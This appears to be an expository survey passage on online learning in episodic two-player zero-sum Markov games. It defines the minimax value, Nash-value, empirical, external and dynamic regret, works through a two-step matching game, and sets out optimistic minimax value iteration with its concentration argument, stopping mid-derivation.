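# Regret bounds for learning minimax play in episodic zero-sum Markov games against changing opponents

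## Zero-sum Markov games and the online learning problem

In a two-player zero-sum Markov game, both players see the current state at each step and choose their actions simultaneously. These actions determine a reward, which one player gains and the other loses, and the probability of each possible next state. Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953), and Solan and Vieille describe it in *Stochastic games* (2015) as the first general dynamic model of a game.

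In the online learning problem, one player, the learner, does not know the game. It plays the same fixed-length game over many episodes against an opponent it does not control, who may play differently in each episode. The natural benchmark is the minimax value, the largest expected total reward that a player who knew the game could guarantee against every opponent. The learner's regret is its total shortfall over all episodes relative to a benchmark of this kind, and the theory consists largely of upper and lower bounds on how fast regret grows with the number of episodes.

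### The game and the players' policies

An episode lasts $H$ steps. At step $h$ the game is in some state $s$. The learner has at most $A$ actions in that state and the opponent has at most $B$. If they choose $a$ and $b$, the learner receives a reward $r_h(s,a,b)$ between 0 and 1, and the game moves to state $s'$ with probability $P_h(s' \mid s,a,b)$. The learner tries to maximize the total reward over the episode, and the opponent tries to minimize it. $r_h$ and $P_h$ may differ from step to step, but they are the same in every episode.

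Papers count states in two ways, which matters when comparing their bounds. Here $S$ is the largest number of states at any one step, as in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020). *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the states of all steps together, and this total, $S_{\text{tot}}$, can be $H$ times larger. It also uses losses instead of rewards, but a loss of $\ell$ corresponds to a reward of $1-\ell$, so this difference is harmless.

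A policy is a complete plan for an episode. A Markov policy assigns a probability distribution over actions based only on the current step and state. A history-dependent policy may also use what happened earlier in the episode; Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) call such policies general in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*. Shapley's games had no fixed length but had a positive chance of stopping at every step, and in them both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Stochastic game*). With a fixed length, the number of remaining steps matters too, so a Markov policy may change with $h$.

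If the learner plays $\mu$ and the opponent plays $\nu$, the value of the pair at state $s$ and step $h$ is the expected reward from there to the end of the episode:

$$V_h^{\mu,\nu}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\nu}\Big[\sum_{t=h}^{H} r_t(s_t,a_t,b_t) \,\Big|\, s_h = s\Big].$$

For Markov policies, one can compute the value backwards from the last step, since the value at each step is the expected reward at that step plus the expected value of the next state. If the opponent keeps $\nu$ fixed, averaging over its actions leaves the learner with a single-agent Markov decision process (MDP). If the opponent switches policies between episodes, the learner therefore faces a different MDP after each switch, although the underlying game stays the same.

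### The minimax value

With a single state and a single step, the game is a matrix of rewards. The learner picks a row and the opponent picks a column, and either may choose at random. In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem for such games. By this theorem, the learner can guarantee the same expected reward whether it must announce its distribution over rows first or hears the opponent's distribution over columns before choosing. That expected reward is the value of the matrix.

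Thuijsman (1992), in *Optimality and equilibria in stochastic games*, describes Shapley's contribution as a combination of these matrix games with Richard Bellman's dynamic programming, the method of solving a problem in stages from the last stage backwards. At step $H$ each state is an ordinary matrix game, and one solves it. At step $H-1$ one adds to every entry the expected value of the state that follows, solves the enlarged matrix, and so on back to the start:

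$$V_h^*(s) = \max_{\mu}\min_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu,\,b\sim\nu}\Big[r_h(s,a,b) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V_{h+1}^*(s')\Big], \qquad V_{H+1}^* = 0.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\nu$ range over distributions on the actions available at $s$. By von Neumann's theorem the order of max and min makes no difference, so Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020) write the recursion both ways in *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium*. Shapley's procedure for games without a fixed length iterates the same map. Kalogiannis (2021) explains in *Shapley's Stochastic Games* that if the procedure starts from the values of the one-step matrices, its $t$-th iterate is the value of a game that stops after at most $t$ further steps. A player who knows $r$ and $P$ therefore has nothing to learn, because a "min-max dynamic program" (*Bayesian Learning in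 Episodic Zero-Sum Games*, 2026) produces optimal play for both sides.

The minimax theorem also holds for the whole game:

$$\max_{\mu}\min_{\nu} V_1^{\mu,\nu}(s) = V_1^*(s) = \min_{\nu}\max_{\mu} V_1^{\mu,\nu}(s).$$

This does not follow directly from the theorem for matrix games. Liu, Wang and Jin note that the value of a policy pair is in general not bilinear (linear in each player's policy when the other's is fixed), because it involves products of the probabilities chosen at successive steps.

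The recursion gives a proof instead. Let $\mu^*$ play, at every state, the maximising distribution that the recursion found there. We show by backward induction that $V_h^{\mu^*,\nu}(s) \ge V_h^*(s)$ for every opponent policy $\nu$. After the last step both sides are zero. Suppose the inequality holds at step $h+1$. Then the matrix that the learner faces at step $h$ has entries at least as large as those in the recursion's matrix. Since $\mu^*$ secures at least $V_h^*(s)$ on the recursion's matrix whichever columns the opponent plays, the inequality also holds at step $h$. The symmetric argument gives the opponent a policy $\nu^*$ that limits the learner to at most $V_h^*(s)$, so $V_h^{\mu^*,\nu^*}(s) = V_h^*(s)$. The pair $(\mu^*,\nu^*)$ is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by deviating alone.

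This guarantee holds even against a history-dependent opponent, because at each state the opponent can only choose a distribution over its columns, and $\mu^*$ is safe against all of them. A learner that knows the game can therefore secure $V^*$ with a Markov policy.

### A two-step matching game

The following small game illustrates these definitions, and later calculations also use it. It has $H=2$ steps, and each player has two actions, 1 and 2. Play starts in state $s_1$. If the players choose the same action there, the game moves to state $x$; otherwise it moves to state $y$. At $x$, the learner receives reward 1 if the actions match and 0 if they differ. The reward is always 0 at $s_1$ and $y$. So $S=2$, because the second step has two possible states, while $S_{\text{tot}}=3$.

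We compute the values by backward induction. At $x$, suppose the learner plays action 1 with probability $p$. Its expected reward is $p$ if the opponent plays 1 and $1-p$ if the opponent plays 2. The smaller of the two is largest at $p=1/2$, so $V^*(x)=1/2$. Also, $V^*(y)=0$. The matrix at $s_1$ therefore has $1/2$ in the matching entries and 0 elsewhere. This is half the matrix at $x$, so $V^*(s_1)=1/4$. Each player's minimax policy plays each action with probability $1/2$, independently at $s_1$ and $x$.

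For any pair of Markov policies, the expected reward is the probability of a match at $s_1$ times the probability of a match at $x$. This gives the following results for a few pairs.

| Learner | Opponent | Match at $s_1$ | Match at $x$ | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin in each state | Any policy | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Always 1 | Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always 1 | Always 2 | 0 | not reached | 0 |
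| 1 with probability 0.6 in each state | Always 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

Bilinearity fails in this example too. Against an opponent who always plays 1, "always 1" earns 1 and "always 2" earns 0, so their average is 1/2. The Markov policy halfway between them, which tosses a fair coin in each state, earns only 1/4. Tossing one coin before the episode and sticking to the result would earn 1/2, but that policy is not Markov, since the action at $x$ depends on the earlier toss.

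### The protocol, episode by episode

The learner does not know $P_h$ and usually does not know $r_h$. It plays $K$ episodes, for a total of $T=KH$ steps. In the version that Liu and colleagues adopted in November 2026, episode $k$ runs as follows.

1. The learner commits to a Markov policy $\mu^k$, which may depend on everything it observed in episodes 1 to $k-1$.
2. The opponent commits to a Markov policy $\nu^k$, possibly after seeing $\mu^k$.
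3. Play starts from a state that an adversary may pick. At each step both players see the state and draw their actions independently from their policies; the reward and the next state follow.
4. The episode ends after step $H$, and both players may revise their policies for the next one.

The opponent in this protocol may know the game and the learner's algorithm, and it may react to everything the learner did in earlier episodes, but it cannot foresee the random draws. In the matching game, this knowledge does not help the opponent against a learner who plays by a fair coin. If the learner commits to playing 1 with probability 0.6, however, the opponent can always play 2, and the learner earns 0.16 instead of 0.25. Since the opponent may respond to the learner's distribution, no learner can guarantee more than $V^*$.

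An adaptive opponent can choose its policies based on the learner's past actions, while an oblivious opponent cannot. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, February 2026) treats the oblivious case in the main text for ease of exposition and the adaptive case in an appendix. Both this paper and the other one by the same four people forbid either player to change policy during an episode.

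Restricting the opponent to Markov policies is a substantive assumption, because the learner's best action in a state can otherwise depend on the past. Suppose the opponent in the matching game chooses its action at $s_1$ by tossing a fair coin and then repeats that action at $x$. A learner who reaches $x$ should also repeat its action from $s_1$. If it keeps only a single estimate for each action at $x$, it will mix the cases where it played 1 with those where it played 2.

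### What the learner observes

In every version the learner sees the states, its own actions and its rewards. In the informed setting it also sees the opponent's action after each step. It can then estimate $P_h$ directly by counting how often each triple $(s,a,b)$ led to each next state, at least for the actions the opponent plays.

In the uninformed setting, the learner does not observe the opponent's actions. Tian and colleagues call this an unknown Markov game, where "unknown" refers to what the learner can observe, since the transition probabilities are initially unknown in the informed setting too. One application that Liu and colleagues mention is a radio transmitter that must pick a channel without knowing what other transmitters are doing at that moment. The learner in Liu and colleagues' work does not even know how many actions the opponent has.

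A learner that cannot see the opponent's actions cannot learn the rules of the game. Suppose that the opponent in the matching game always plays 1. The learner finds that action 1 at $s_1$ always leads to $x$ and action 2 always to $y$, and that at $x$ action 1 always earns the reward and action 2 never does. However long play continues, the learner would observe the same things in a game where the opponent's actions have no effect and its own actions always have these consequences. Yet the minimax value is 1/4 in the matching game and 1 in the other. Tian and colleagues conclude that, in general, even infinitely many episodes do not suffice to learn the transition function, so an algorithm that explores first and then commits to the policy it has computed cannot succeed. An informed learner would at least see that the opponent had never tried action 2.

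Liu, Wang and Jin study a setting with more feedback, in which the opponent reveals its whole policy at the end of each episode. If an episode of the matching game goes to $y$, an informed learner, who sees only the opponent's actions, finds out nothing about how the opponent would have played at $x$. A learner who sees the policy knows the exact probabilities there.

The two-player format also covers games with more players. A learner facing $m-1$ other players can treat them as a single opponent whose action combines all of theirs. If each of them has $A$ actions, this opponent has $B=A^{m-1}$ actions, so it matters a great deal whether a regret bound depends on $B$. The other players need not be hostile, because the learner compares its performance with what it can guarantee whatever they do.

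### The contrast with self-play

Much of the literature on Markov games concerns self-play, in which one algorithm controls both players to find an equilibrium. Bai and Jin (2020), in *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, motivate their work by the superhuman performance that programs have reached this way. In self-play, the rewards collected during training are of secondary interest, and algorithms are usually judged by how many episodes they need before they can output a good pair of policies. Tian and colleagues see self-play as the right model for training in a simulator, and the online problem as the right one for a player that keeps learning throughout its life.

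In practice, self-play and online learning differ in how much control the learner has over exploration. A self-play algorithm chooses actions for both players, so if it has never seen the opponent's action 2 in the matching game, it can play that action itself. An online learner has to wait for the opponent to play it, and the opponent may avoid it for 9,000 of 10,000 episodes. An online method therefore needs a guarantee that holds no matter which parts of the game the opponent reveals, or when.

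### Rates of growth

Papers usually state regret bounds in $\tilde{O}(\cdot)$ notation, which omits constants and logarithmic factors. For example, regret of $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{H^5SABK})$ is at most a constant times $\sqrt{H^5SABK}$ times a power of $\log(HSABK/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the probability with which the guarantee may fail. Some papers write bounds in terms of $T=KH$, so $\sqrt{T}=\sqrt{HK}$.

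What matters most is the power of $K$. Regret that grows in proportion to $K$ means that the learner may never improve. If total regret is of order $\sqrt{K}$, dividing by $K$ gives an average loss per episode of order $1/\sqrt{K}$, which shrinks to zero. A total of order $K^{2/3}$ also gives a vanishing average, of order $K^{-1/3}$, but far more slowly. Leaving constants and logarithms aside:

| Episodes $K$ | $\sqrt{K}$ | Average loss | $K^{2/3}$ | Average loss |
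|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 22 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 464 | 0.046 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

Halving the average loss takes four times as many episodes at the $\sqrt{K}$ rate and eight times as many at the $K^{2/3}$ rate. When the average is small, a few episodes can still be very bad, including late ones.

Constants still matter. In the matching game, a learner can fall short of $V^*$ by at most 1/4 per episode, so its total shortfall is at most $K/4$. A bound of $50\sqrt{K}$ is therefore uninformative there until $K$ exceeds 40,000.

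The square root comes from statistical error. After $n$ observations of a random quantity, the error of the average is typically of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the learner's loss in episode $n$ is about as large as its remaining error, the total loss over $K$ episodes is about $1+1/\sqrt{2}+\dots+1/\sqrt{K}$, which is less than $2\sqrt{K}$. No algorithm can improve on this order in general, because an MDP is a Markov game in which the opponent has only one action, and researchers have proved a lower bound of order $\sqrt{K}$ for MDPs.

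## What the learner's regret is measured against

Every version of regret is a benchmark total minus the learner's total expected reward, and the versions differ only in the benchmark. For one opponent in the matching game, four common benchmarks come to 2,500, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 over 10,000 episodes. Interpreting a bound of order $\sqrt{K}$ therefore requires knowing which benchmark it uses.

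### Four definitions

Write $s_1^k$ for the state in which episode $k$ starts. Let $G_K$ be the learner's total expected reward, that is, the sum of $V_1^{\mu^k,\nu^k}(s_1^k)$ over all $K$ episodes. Nash-value regret compares this total with the minimax value:

$$\mathrm{NR}_K = \Big( \sum_{k=1}^K V_1^*(s_1^k) \Big) - G_K.$$

This benchmark depends on the game and the starting states, but not on how the opponent plays.

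External regret compares the learner with the best single policy that someone could have picked after seeing all of the opponent's policies $\nu^1,\dots,\nu^K$:

$$\mathrm{ER}_K = \Big( \max_{\mu} \sum_{k=1}^K V_1^{\mu,\nu^k}(s_1^k) \Big) - G_K.$$

The maximum is over Markov policies. Liu, Wang and Jin also take it over history-dependent policies, which cannot make the regret smaller. In both cases the formula holds the opponent's policies fixed, although an adaptive opponent might have played differently against $\mu$. Policy regret is a separate notion that accounts for such reactions.

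Dynamic regret allows the comparison policy to change in every episode:

$$\mathrm{DR}_K = \Big( \sum_{k=1}^K \max_{\mu} V_1^{\mu,\nu^k}(s_1^k) \Big) - G_K.$$

Dynamic regret comes from the study of a single agent whose environment changes over time. *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020) uses it when both rewards and transition probabilities change, and *Dynamic Regret of Policy Optimization in Non-stationary Environments* (2020) uses it when only rewards change. In a game, the learner's environment changes when the opponent switches policies.

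The fourth definition, empirical Nash-value regret, is much newer; Liu and colleagues introduced it in February 2026. For each state, collect the $K$ action distributions that the opponent's policies prescribed there. Then solve the game backwards as for the minimax value, but let the opponent choose only from this collection:

$$V_h^{\mathrm{emp}}(s) = \max_{\mu}\; \min_{\nu \in \{\nu_h^1(\cdot\mid s),\dots,\nu_h^K(\cdot\mid s)\}} \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu,\,b\sim\nu}\Big[ r_h(s,a,b) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)\, V_{h+1}^{\mathrm{emp}}(s') \Big],$$

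with $V_{H+1}^{\mathrm{emp}} = 0$. As in the minimax recursion, $\mu$ ranges over distributions on the learner's actions at $s$. The regret is

$$\mathrm{ENR}_K = \Big( \sum_{k=1}^K V_1^{\mathrm{emp}}(s_1^k) \Big) - G_K.$$

Letting the restricted opponent mix the collected distributions would not change the benchmark. The expected reward is linear in the opponent's distribution, so no mixture is better for the opponent than its best component. The collection includes the distributions that the opponent's policies prescribed at states that play never reached. A learner usually cannot compute the benchmark even after the last episode, so it is useful only for analysing algorithms.

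All four formulas use the learner's expected reward in each episode. Some papers, such as *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (Wei, Hong and Lu, 2017), subtract the rewards the learner actually received. The two conventions differ by a sum of $K$ random errors, each with mean zero and size at most $H$, so the difference is typically of order $H\sqrt{K}$ or less. In the matching game, a learner who tosses fair coins expects 2,500 from 10,000 episodes, and its actual total has a standard deviation of about 43.

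### Why the four regrets always come in the same order

For every game, every learner and every sequence of Markov opponent policies,

$$\mathrm{NR}_K \;\le\; \mathrm{ENR}_K \;\le\; \mathrm{ER}_K \;\le\; \mathrm{DR}_K.$$

All four subtract the same learner's reward, so it is enough to compare the benchmarks.

We first compare Nash-value regret with empirical regret. Backward induction shows that $V_h^*(s) \le V_h^{\mathrm{emp}}(s)$ at every state. Both values are zero after the last step. If the inequality holds at step $h+1$, then for each pair of actions at step $h$, the immediate reward plus the expected later value is at least as large in the empirical recursion as in the Nash recursion. The opponent in the empirical recursion also minimises over fewer distributions. Neither difference can lower the value, so the inequality holds at step $h$.

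The comparison between empirical and external regret needs one policy that does well against the whole sequence of opponents. Let $\mu^{\mathrm{emp}}$ play, at each state, the distribution that attains the maximum in the empirical recursion. This policy earns at least the empirical value against every policy the opponent actually played:

$$V_h^{\mu^{\mathrm{emp}},\nu^k}(s) \ge V_h^{\mathrm{emp}}(s) \quad \text{for all } k, h \text{ and } s.$$

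Again both sides are zero after the last step. Suppose the inequality holds at step $h+1$. At step $h$,

$$\begin{aligned}
V_h^{\mu^{\mathrm{emp}},\nu^k}(s)
&= \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu_h^{\mathrm{emp}},\,b\sim\nu_h^k}\Big[ r_h(s,a,b) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)\, V_{h+1}^{\mu^{\mathrm{emp}},\nu^k}(s') \Big] \\
&\ge \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu_h^{\mathrm{emp}},\,b\sim\nu_h^k}\Big[ r_h(s,a,b) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)\, V_{h+1}^{\mathrm{emp}}(s') \Big] \\
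&\ge V_h^{\mathrm{emp}}(s).
\end{aligned}$$

The first inequality uses the induction hypothesis. The second holds because $\nu_h^k(\cdot\mid s)$ is one of the distributions over which the empirical recursion minimises. Summing over the episodes shows that $\mu^{\mathrm{emp}}$ earns at least the empirical benchmark. Since $\mu^{\mathrm{emp}}$ is a single Markov policy, the best such policy in hindsight earns at least as much.

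External regret cannot exceed dynamic regret, because choosing the best policy separately for each episode is at least as good as choosing one policy for all of them.

Because of this order, an upper bound on empirical regret is also an upper bound on Nash-value regret, and a proof that no learner can achieve small external regret also rules out small dynamic regret. When the opponent never changes its policy, the empirical recursion minimises over a single distribution at each state, so it computes the best response and the last three regrets are equal. If the opponent plays its own minimax policy in every episode, even the best response earns only $V^*$, so all four regrets are equal.

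### The matching game against two opponents

In the matching game, the learner earns 1 only if the actions match at both $s_1$ and $x$. Suppose first that the opponent always plays 1. The learner's best response is to play 1 at both states, which earns 1. The only distribution in the collection at $x$ puts all its weight on action 1, so $V^{\mathrm{emp}}(x)=1$. The same reasoning at $s_1$ gives $V^{\mathrm{emp}}(s_1)=1$, so the empirical value equals the best-response value.

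Now suppose the opponent plays "always 1" in odd episodes and "always 2" in even ones, with $K$ even. The collection at $x$ contains both pure actions, and their mixtures are all the distributions the opponent could ever use. The same is true at $s_1$. The empirical value therefore falls back to the minimax value, 1/4. For the external benchmark, let a Markov policy play 1 with probability $p$ at $s_1$ and $q$ at $x$. It earns $pq$ in odd episodes and $(1-p)(1-q)$ in even ones, for an average of

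$$\tfrac12\big(pq + (1-p)(1-q)\big) \le \tfrac12,$$

and "always 1" attains 1/2. A comparator that may switch every episode earns 1 each time.

| Benchmark per episode | Opponent always plays 1 | Opponent alternates |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax value | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Empirical value | 1 | 1/4 |
| Best fixed policy | 1 | 1/2 |
| Best response in each episode | 1 | 1 |

The regret then depends on what the learner earns. Here are the average regrets per episode of a few learners.

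| Learner and opponent | Earns | Nash-value | Empirical | External | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coins, opponent always plays 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Always 1, opponent always plays 1 | 1 | −3/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coins, opponent alternates | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Always 1, opponent alternates | 1/2 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Matches every time, opponent alternates | 1 | −3/4 | −3/4 | −1/2 | 0 |

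Negative regret entries are valid. A learner that earns more than the minimax value against a weak opponent has negative Nash-value regret. External regret is negative if the learner adapts to the opponent's changes and earns more than any fixed policy would have. Dynamic regret is never negative, because no policy earns more than the best response within an episode.

### What a learner has to do under each benchmark

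Cravic, Gast and Gaujal (2023) point out in *Decentralized model-free reinforcement learning in stochastic games with average-reward objective* that, under the minimax benchmark, the learner must find a defence that works against the opponent but need not exploit the opponent's weaknesses. Against an opponent who always plays 1, the fair-coin learner has zero Nash-value regret however many episodes they play. But it collects only a quarter of the available reward, so its external regret is large.

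Liu, Wang and Jin use rock-paper-scissors to argue for the more demanding standard. In their example, the opponent plays rock in the first half of the games and paper in the second. The minimax policy, uniform random play, breaks even on average however predictable the opponent is, but a learner that notices the pattern can win a constant fraction of the games.

The four benchmarks also have different values in this example. Score a win as 1, a tie as 1/2 and a loss as 0. The minimax value is 1/2. For the empirical value, the learner can assume that the opponent never plays scissors, so its best plan is paper with probability 2/3 and scissors with probability 1/3. This earns 2/3 against rock and $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac13=\tfrac23$ against paper. The best fixed action in hindsight is paper, which wins every game in the first half and ties every game in the second, for an average of 3/4.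 The best response in each game always wins, for an average of 1. Over 10,000 games, the benchmarks total 5,000, about 6,667, 7,500 and 10,000, respectively.

Because regret is summed over episodes, high reward in early episodes can also offset low reward later. Suppose the opponent in the matching game plays "always 1" for 100 episodes and "always 2" for the next 300, while the learner plays 1 throughout. The learner earns 100 in the first phase and nothing afterwards. The minimax benchmark is $400/4=100$, so the learner's Nash-value regret is zero despite 300 consecutive episodes with no reward. Its empirical regret is also zero, since the opponent has used both actions at both states. "Always 2" would have earned 300, so the external regret is 200, and the dynamic regret is 300.

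Dynamic regret lies at the other extreme, where no learner can do well in general. Suppose the opponent tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between "always 1" and "always 2". Any learner matches at $s_1$ with probability 1/2, so it expects to earn at most 1/2 per episode, while the best response earns 1. Every learner therefore has an expected dynamic regret of at least $K/2$, even if it sees the opponent's actions. For this reason, Liu and colleagues note that algorithms with dynamic-regret guarantees have bounds that are linear in $K$ in the worst case when applied to games. Useful dynamic-regret bounds need a limit on how much the opponent changes.

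External regret is a more sensible measure against the coin-tossing opponent. The best fixed policy in hindsight is "always 1" or "always 2", whichever suited more of the tosses. Over 10,000 episodes it earns about 5,040 on average, while a learner who always plays 1 expects to earn 5,000. The regret of about 40 is of order $\sqrt{K}$ and comes from unforeseeable luck.

### Why the minimax benchmark became standard

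In a game with one state and one step, a learner can both defend itself and exploit its opponent's weaknesses. As Liu, Wang and Jin point out, standard algorithms based on exponential weights compete with the best fixed action in hindsight, and by the ordering above they also secure the minimax value. These guarantees are a reason to consider external regret for Markov games as well.

In 2017, Wei and colleagues described both options, comparing the learner with the value of the game or with the best stationary response to the opponent. They chose the value, following R-MAX, an algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002. Xie and colleagues made the same choice for games with a fixed length. They observe that if regret grows more slowly than $K$ against every opponent, then in the long run the learner's average reward is no worse than the best it could guarantee. They left exploiting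 weak opponents to future work and expected that it would need a different algorithm.

The stronger benchmark, external regret, turned out to be intractable in general. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) showed that a polynomial-time algorithm with sublinear external regret would also solve learning parity with noise, a problem that cryptographers assume is hard. The game in their proof has only two states and two actions per player, and the opponent can be limited to Markov policies fixed in advance. This hardness result concerns computing time, but later lower bounds showed that achieving sublinear external regret can also take a number of episodes exponential in $H$. Tian and colleagues proved such a bound for the case where the opponent's actions are hidden, and presented Nash-value regret as a "more modest goal."

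When there are several other players, the modest goal of matching the minimax value is justified because, as Tian and colleagues point out, those players may collude against the learner, and the learner can secure this value even then. The minimax value is never more than the learner would receive at a Nash equilibrium of the many-player game, so a learner that meets this benchmark may still do worse than it would at equilibrium.

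Without further assumptions, the learner cannot always attain even the minimax value. In the games that Wei and colleagues study, play never restarts, and an opponent might be able to trap the learner in a bad state forever. A learner who does not yet know the game could enter such a state and lose a constant amount at every later step. They therefore assume that the learner can always reach every state within a bounded expected time, whatever the opponent does. In episodic games, the learner loses at most $H$ from a mistake, because the next episode starts afresh.

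Terminology in this area still causes confusion. Wei and colleagues and Xie and colleagues bound regret against the minimax value when the opponent's actions are visible. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues cited both works for this setting in their introduction, but wrote that guarantees of sublinear external regret are well established there. The lower bound of Liu, Wang and Jin rules out sublinear external regret with visible actions unless $K$ is exponentially large in $H$.

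### Why Liu and colleagues added the empirical benchmark

The minimax benchmark is the same whether the opponent changes constantly or never changes. Against a fixed Markov opponent, single-agent algorithms achieve external regret of order $\sqrt{K}$. The best earlier result for hidden actions, by Tian and colleagues, gave only $K^{2/3}$ for such an opponent, and measured regret only against the minimax value. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues therefore looked for a notion of regret that would equal external regret when the opponent is fixed and become easier as the opponent's behaviour varies more.

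The benchmark restricts the opponent to what it actually played, so if the opponent in the matching game always plays 1, the learner has to find the policy that earns 1. If the opponent plays action 1 with a probability that varies between 0.9 and 1 at both states, the benchmark is still $0.9\times0.9=0.81$, more than three times the minimax value. The learner therefore has to exploit any weakness that the opponent shows in every episode, but the benchmark still avoids the general obstacles to small external regret.

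The benchmark ignores how often the opponent used each policy, though. If the opponent plays "always 1" in 9,999 episodes and "always 2" in one, the empirical value falls from 1 to 1/4 for all 10,000 episodes, including those before the change. The total benchmark is then 2,500, while a learner playing "always 1" would have earned 9,999. A learner could therefore earn only 2,500 against an almost perfectly predictable opponent and still have no empirical regret.

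A second weakness is that the restricted opponent chooses separately at each state, so it can combine parts of different policies. Suppose that in odd episodes the opponent tosses a fair coin at $s_1$ and plays 1 at $x$, and in even episodes it plays 1 at $s_1$ and tosses a fair coin at $x$. A learner who always plays 1 earns 1/2 in every episode, and no response earns more. But the restricted opponent can toss coins at both states, which the real opponent never did in a single episode, and this lowers the empirical value to 1/4.

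Because the opponent chooses separately at each state, the recursion can run backwards one state at a time, as it does for the minimax value. If the opponent instead had to pick one of its complete policies, its choice at $s_1$ would determine its choice at $x$, so the value of $x$ could not be computed on its own.

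## Optimistic minimax value iteration when the opponent's actions are visible

In the informed setting, the learner can estimate the transition probabilities by counting, which is enough for Nash-value regret of order $\sqrt K$ even if the opponent changes policy every episode. The algorithm solves the estimated game backwards, as Shapley's recursion does for a known game, but first it raises each entry by an amount that is larger the less the learner knows about that entry.

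Xie and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for games with a linear structure, which include games with finitely many states and actions. The version below handles the finite case with a table. It follows the order of their proof but replaces their regression with counting, which improves the bound for this case from $H^2\sqrt{(SAB)^3K}$ to $H^2S\sqrt{ABK}$, up to logarithms.

### The algorithm

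Let $N_h^k(s,a,b)$ be the number of episodes before episode $k$ in which the players chose $a$ and $b$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and let $N_h^k(s,a,b,s')$ be the number of those in which the game then moved to $s'$. We assume for now that the learner knows the reward function. Liu, Wang and Jin assume the same, reasoning that the transitions are harder to learn. Before episode $k$, the learner sets $\bar V_{H+1}^k=0$ and carries out steps 1 to 3 for $h=H,H-1,\dots,1$.

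1. Estimate the transition probabilities by the observed frequencies, $\hat P_h^k(s'\mid s,a,b)=N_h^k(s,a,b,s')/N_h^k(s,a,b)$. For a triple that has never occurred, any distribution will do. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024), which builds a similar table for a different kind of regret, uses the uniform one.

2. Fill in an optimistic table, with a bonus $\beta$ that shrinks as the count grows:

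$$\bar Q_h^k(s,a,b)=\min\Big\{r_h(s,a,b)+\sum_{s'}\hat P_h^k(s'\mid s,a,b)\,\bar V_{h+1}^k(s')+\beta\big(N_h^k(s,a,b)\big),\; H-h+1\Big\}.$$

3. At each state, solve the zero-sum matrix game whose payoffs are $\bar Q_h^k(s,\cdot,\cdot)$:

$$\bar V_h^k(s)=\max_{\mu}\min_{b}\sum_a \mu(a)\,\bar Q_h^k(s,a,b),$$

   and let $\mu_h^k(\cdot\mid s)$ be a distribution that attains the maximum.

4. Play the episode with $\mu^k$, record the states and both players' actions, and update the counts.

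The bonus is

$$\beta(n)=H\sqrt{\frac{\iota}{2n}}\quad\text{for } n\ge 1,\qquad \beta(0)=H,\qquad \iota=S\ln 2+\ln\frac{HSABK}{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is a failure probability that the learner chooses. Apart from logarithms, $\beta(n)$ is $H\sqrt{S/n}$.

The cap $H-h+1$ is the most reward that can remain from step $h$ onwards. It keeps the optimistic values between 0 and $H$, which the choice of $\beta$ relies on. Each matrix game in step 3 can be solved as a linear program, so planning an episode requires at most $HS$ linear programs. Self-play versions must also keep a lower estimate for the other player, but a learner who controls one side needs only the upper estimate.

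The learner uses the opponent's actions only to identify which cell of the table each transition belongs to. It never estimates the opponent's policy.

### Why the bonus is this large

Differences between $\hat P_h^k$ and $P_h$ cause errors in the optimistic table by changing the expected value of the next state. For a fixed function $V$ with values between 0 and $H$, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in this expected value. The average of $V$ over $n$ independent draws of the next state exceeds its mean by more than $t$ with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2/H^2}$.

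The learner's function $\bar V_{h+1}^k$ is not fixed in advance, though. It depends on which states play reached in earlier episodes, and so on the same draws that determine $\hat P_h^k$. The bound must therefore hold for all functions at once. Since the error is linear in $V$, its largest value occurs at a function that takes only the values 0 and $H$, and there are at most $2^S$ of those. (Replacing $V$ by $H-V$ flips the sign of the error, so this covers errors in both directions.) Adding up the $2^S$ failure probabilities shows that the error exceeds $H\sqrt{\iota/(2n)}$ with probability at most

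$$2^S e^{-\iota}=\frac{\delta}{HSABK}.$$

The $S$ appears under the square root because the bound must hold uniformly over functions. Xie and colleagues face the same difficulty with an infinite class of functions, which they cover with a finite grid. Their argument uses the fact that the value of a zero-sum matrix game never changes by more than the largest change in any of its entries.

A second worry is that the opponent decides when a cell $(h,s,a,b)$ is visited, possibly based on everything that has happened so far, but this does no harm. Suppose the game drew a list of $K$ next states for each cell before play began, and the $n$-th visit to a cell used the $n$-th entry in its list. The opponent can influence how many entries are used but cannot foresee or change the unused ones, so the first $n$ entries are independent draws from $P_h(\cdot\mid s,a,b)$ whatever the opponent does. The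 argument would fail if $P_h$ changed between episodes, because a list would then mix draws from different distributions.

There are at most $HSAB$ lists, and each has $K$ possible lengths. With probability at least $1-\delta$, then, the following holds for every cell, every episode and every $V$ with values in $[0,H]$:

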